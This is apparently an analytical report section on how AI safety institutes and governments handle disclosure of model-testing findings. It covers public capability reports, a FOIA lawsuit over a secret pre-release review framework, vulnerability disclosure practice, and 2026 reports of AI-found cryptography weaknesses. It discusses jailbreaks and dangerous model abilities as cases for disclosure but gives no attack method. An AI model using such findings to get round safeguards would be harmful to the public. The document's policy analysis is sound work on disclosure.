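AISI could publish a short entry for every test without revealing how to carry out an attack. Each entry would list the model, the dates, the number of serious flaws and how many the developer had fixed by launch. Developers might resist, but most already tell the public that AISI has tested their models, and the entries would show what the tests found.

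### What the American centre has published

The US AI Safety Institute's first joint report with AISI, in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out four weeks after the model. The second covered OpenAI's o1 and came out 13 days after its release. The American testers gave o1 40 public cyber security challenges. It solved 18 (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best of the other models they tested. Three of the challenges that only o1 solved involved cryptography.

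Both institutes tested the models before release and published their reports afterwards. The reports named the models, described the tests and warned that the results were preliminary. Neither report seems to have reduced the institutes' access, since OpenAI and Anthropic continued to supply models.

The centre later published evaluations of Chinese models, including two of DeepSeek's. Then in June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter.

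The instruction hides little from attackers. The security argument for it is that a government ranking of models by hacking ability would help criminals choose which one to use and spies choose which one to steal, but developers already advertise these abilities when they launch a model, and AISI publishes its own results for American models. The instruction mostly deprives Americans of their own government's check on what the companies say.

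Members of Congress from both parties have written to the administration to object or ask for explanations, but individual members can't compel an answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, though the majority party normally controls that decision.

### The lawsuit over the testing framework

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, has gone to court instead. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anybody can request federal records, and an agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August 2026 the group requested the White House's framework for reviewing models before release, and on 1 September it sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments, the White House's cyber security office and its science and technology office.

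The complaint describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. That is a plaintiff's description, but VandeHei (2026), a journalist who approves of the government's cooperation with the companies, later used almost the same words. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* says that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

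On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. The science office then released 132 pages, far sooner than such offices usually do. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of interest blacked out. The pages did show that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

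On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the whole arrangement. The government had agreed that month to produce documents, but on 30 October it declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It sent an index of what it was withholding instead. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the contents:

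| Records | Pages | Government's grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; cyber security information law; internal and presidential communications |
| Draft executive order of 24 May, cited for the legal authority | 7 | Internal and presidential communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security; cyber security information law; confidential business information |

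The government's case for withholding information is strongest for the partners' names. A thief with a list of the companies that hold an unreleased hacking model would know where to look for it. The government could still publish how many partners there are and how it chooses them.

The case for withholding the framework itself is weaker. Officials went through it with invited companies four days after the date on the document, so it is hard to see it as purely internal. American courts have also generally refused to let agencies use the exemption for internal deliberations to hide rules they have adopted. The national security claim could be sound if the text says exactly which abilities trigger a review. But the government says it can't release any part of the seven pages, so that claim would also have to cover the deadlines and the developer's right to refuse.

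The index describes the partners as "cleared" for access before release, which suggests that the government does more than advise on who gets a model. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6.

Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Nobody has shown that either has happened here. But a company that suspected favouritism would have no published rule to cite. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

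### How software researchers disclose flaws

Computer security has a well-tested way of deciding when to publish, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company confirms the flaw, works out which versions have it and writes a fix. It then releases the fix with a public notice on a date the two sides have agreed. If the flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them publish at the same time.

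The researcher also sets a deadline, so that the company can't bury the report. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero shortens the deadline to seven days.

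In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw to a company, it announces the product's name and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. People who depend on the product learn that a flaw has been reported, and the company knows they are waiting for a fix.

An institute could follow nearly the same steps for a jailbreak: give the developer the prompts, wait for a fix, test it and publish a description. It would have to agree on the deadline with the developer before testing began, because a developer that had never accepted one could treat publication as a breach of confidence. It would also need to warn other developers early, since an attack on one chatbot often works on others.

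Some parts of the procedure don't carry over to AI. A software fix usually removes the flaw, whereas a new filter may stop one version of a jailbreak but not the next. An open model's developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Some information should stay secret even after any disclosure deadline, because instructions for making a virus remain dangerous after a chatbot stops giving them.

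It is harder still to decide when to disclose a dangerous ability. If a model is very good at breaking into networks, the developer can restrict who uses it but can't remove the ability with an update. The delay before publication should therefore depend on how fast the networks' owners can prepare.

### How the US government decides whether to reveal a flaw

Governments sometimes want to keep a security flaw secret so that they can use it. The United States decides whether to do so through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known sends it to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more business days to object. If any agency objects, the agencies have seven business days to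 try to agree.

Disputes over whether to disclose a software flaw go to a review board, whose members include the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Treasury and Commerce. They consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for spying or law enforcement, and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. They vote if they can't agree. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the board chooses to withhold the flaw, it reviews it again every year.

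The government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023, but it doesn't publish the number it kept secret. The process also has large exceptions. An agreement with a partner can exclude a flaw from the process, so a developer's confidentiality agreement might also exclude something found during a model test.

Keeping a flaw secret makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 secret flaws, estimated that outsiders would publicly disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. At that rate, the share would reach about 25% within five years. AI probably raises the rate, because thousands of people can now use the same model to search the same software. If a model found the flaw, a yearly review of whether to keep it secret may be too slow.

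For an AI institute, a process like this would at least make someone write down the case for secrecy and let other departments dispute it. But the NSA both runs the secretariat and has a vote, and it has the most to gain from keeping flaws secret. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) thinks the process already favours secrecy. A version for AI would need an independent chair and a seat for the testing institute. It would also have to move faster, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview alone found thousands of flaws.

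### Proposals for reporting dangerous abilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government clearing house for evidence that an AI model has abilities useful for both protection and attack. Developers, evaluators and others would send reports to a coordinator. The coordinator would pass important ones to "defenders", such as the agencies responsible for biosecurity or critical infrastructure, who would analyse them and prepare a response. This would give defenders more time, but it relies on the coordinator to recognise important reports and send them to the right people.

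*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests sending different safety information to governments, other developers and independent experts. A rival developer could then learn about a hazard without learning everything governments are told. Companies could begin reporting voluntarily, and regulators could require some reports later.

Outside researchers also need a way to report flaws in AI systems. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose standard report forms, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a centre that passes reports to every company affected. AISI or its American counterpart could run such a centre, but it would have to show researchers that it wouldn't suppress reports to please a developer.

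### The cryptography findings of late 2026

All these procedures would have worked poorly for a case that arose in 2026, when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics.

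When someone connects to a bank's website, their browser and the bank rely on a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common systems, reversing it means finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied together. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem. A mathematical shortcut could let an attacker read private messages or impersonate a website, and would work against every program that used the same system. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they have the shortcut.

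VandeHei says that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the US testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies hadn't broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Their conversations with the administration had begun in the summer and stayed secret for months.

#### What officials told the public

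On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to the statement on the NSA website. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also told the owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer systems use different mathematics, and the companies say the systems aren't affected by the weaknesses.

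The two announcements were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) points out that the NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat". A threat can be significant without being immediate, but neither announcement said which systems were weak or how long they would last. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued a short statement the next day. Soghoian notes that the statement named no algorithm and didn't seem to address the private findings, although the testing centre that had reportedly heard about them is part of NIST.

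Experts guessed at the missing information. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had told people to remove. He inferred that the secret might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", though cryptographers can mean much less by that word than it suggests. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that other experts urged calm and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

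Valsorda's inference shows how hard it is to warn people without revealing the danger, because anyone who tells them what to replace also tells attackers roughly where to look. If he is right, the government's silence about the algorithms now protects little and still leaves most organisations unsure what to replace first.

#### What the NSA asked for

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei adds that officials feared China might steal the work.

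Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering rules for this kind of research. The rules could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). They could also limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses using AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

It isn't clear how much research has stopped. Constantin, citing Reuters, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work, but VandeHei couldn't establish whether all three had. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

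In the joint statement, the companies said they had consulted the US government on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and wouldn't publish their methods or exact timelines. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

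#### Should the research slow down?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully but keep looking for them. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less research would leave them with less reason to trust its replacement. Goldwasser also doubts that a discovery can stay within one country or a few laboratories. She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without that financial interest would make the same argument.

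The history of cryptography partly supports her. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's GCHQ, secretly invented an encryption system equivalent to RSA. Three academics found it independently and announced it in 1977. But in the 1970s IBM researchers also discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers, agreed with the NSA to keep it secret, and strengthened a new American encryption standard against it. The secret lasted around 16 years, until academics published the method in about 1990. In the meantime, secrecy protected the American standard, but designers elsewhere produced ciphers that the method could break.

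Secrecy probably won't last that long now. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. They don't specify in their statement whether they found the same ones, but others with similar models could presumably find weaknesses too.

A pause in the research could still help if it delayed attackers more than defenders. It would reduce the amount of dangerous work available to steal, and the companies are probably ahead of most rivals. But replacing encryption in hospitals, cars and power stations takes years, so a few months' delay achieves little unless the owners use the time. Owners can't plan well without knowing which systems to replace first. It seems better to continue the research in secure conditions, publish the names of the weak systems soon, and keep the methods secret for longer.

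The NSA also shouldn't decide alone, because it has a conflict of interest. If it got the first look, it would know about a weakness before anyone whose only job is to protect people. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government and independent cryptographers to receive briefings they are free to discuss. Such briefings would be difficult while the method is secret, but a small panel could see the evidence and publish a judgement of how urgent the threat is.

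### Applying the criteria to four findings

What an institute should publish depends on who can reduce the harm, how much time they need, how much the details would help an attacker, and how soon someone else is likely to find the same thing. The table applies these criteria to four findings. The deadlines are starting points, and an institute should shorten them if attackers are already using the information.

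| Finding | Developer | Institute's own government | Other governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak makes a public chatbot give instructions for a pathogen | Full method and transcripts, the same day | Severity the same day; transcripts only to cleared biologists | Type of attack, within a week | Model, severity and whether a fix exists, after the fix or 90 days; never the instructions |
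| An unreleased model can break into well-defended networks | Full results, at once | Full results, at once | Score and advice for defenders, before release | Model, score and test conditions, on release day; attack steps only after network owners have fixed the flaws |
| A developer's model finds a weakness in common encryption | Already has the method | Full method to a small group that includes the civilian standards agency, at once | Names of the weak systems and advice, within days | Names and urgency, within 30 days; method after critical systems have changed, with a review every three months |
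| AI has doubled the speed of a developer's research | Draft for factual corrections, within two weeks | Estimate, evidence and doubts, at once | Estimate and its range, within a month | Estimate and its range, within three months; no research techniques |

The four views of an institute's role would differ least over the jailbreak, and none of them gives a reason to publish the instructions. Supporters of an advisory institute might give a cooperative developer more than 90 days, while supporters of legal powers would want to fine a developer that still did nothing. Supporters of private auditors could have one confirm the fix.

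They would disagree more about the hacking model. People who favour a security agency would let it protect American systems before foreign governments saw the results, as the White House wanted in September. That could leave a British hospital exposed to a model whose abilities the American government already understood. An advisory institute would prefer to share the score before release, but might need the developer's permission.

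For the encryption weakness, supporters of a security agency would probably keep even the names secret until officials had secured the most sensitive networks. Supporters of a statute would accept a limited delay and let a court or legislative committee review any extension. An auditor could check that the company had stored the method safely, but could not easily judge whether a foreign intelligence service was close to finding it.

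Different kinds of institute would also disclose the research speedup differently, because nobody can fix it with an update and the company may be the only one with the evidence. An advisory institute would publish what the developer agreed to, and a private auditor might report only to the company's board. A regulator could demand the figures and publish a range over the company's objection. A security agency might classify the estimate to keep it from China, which would also keep it from American voters.
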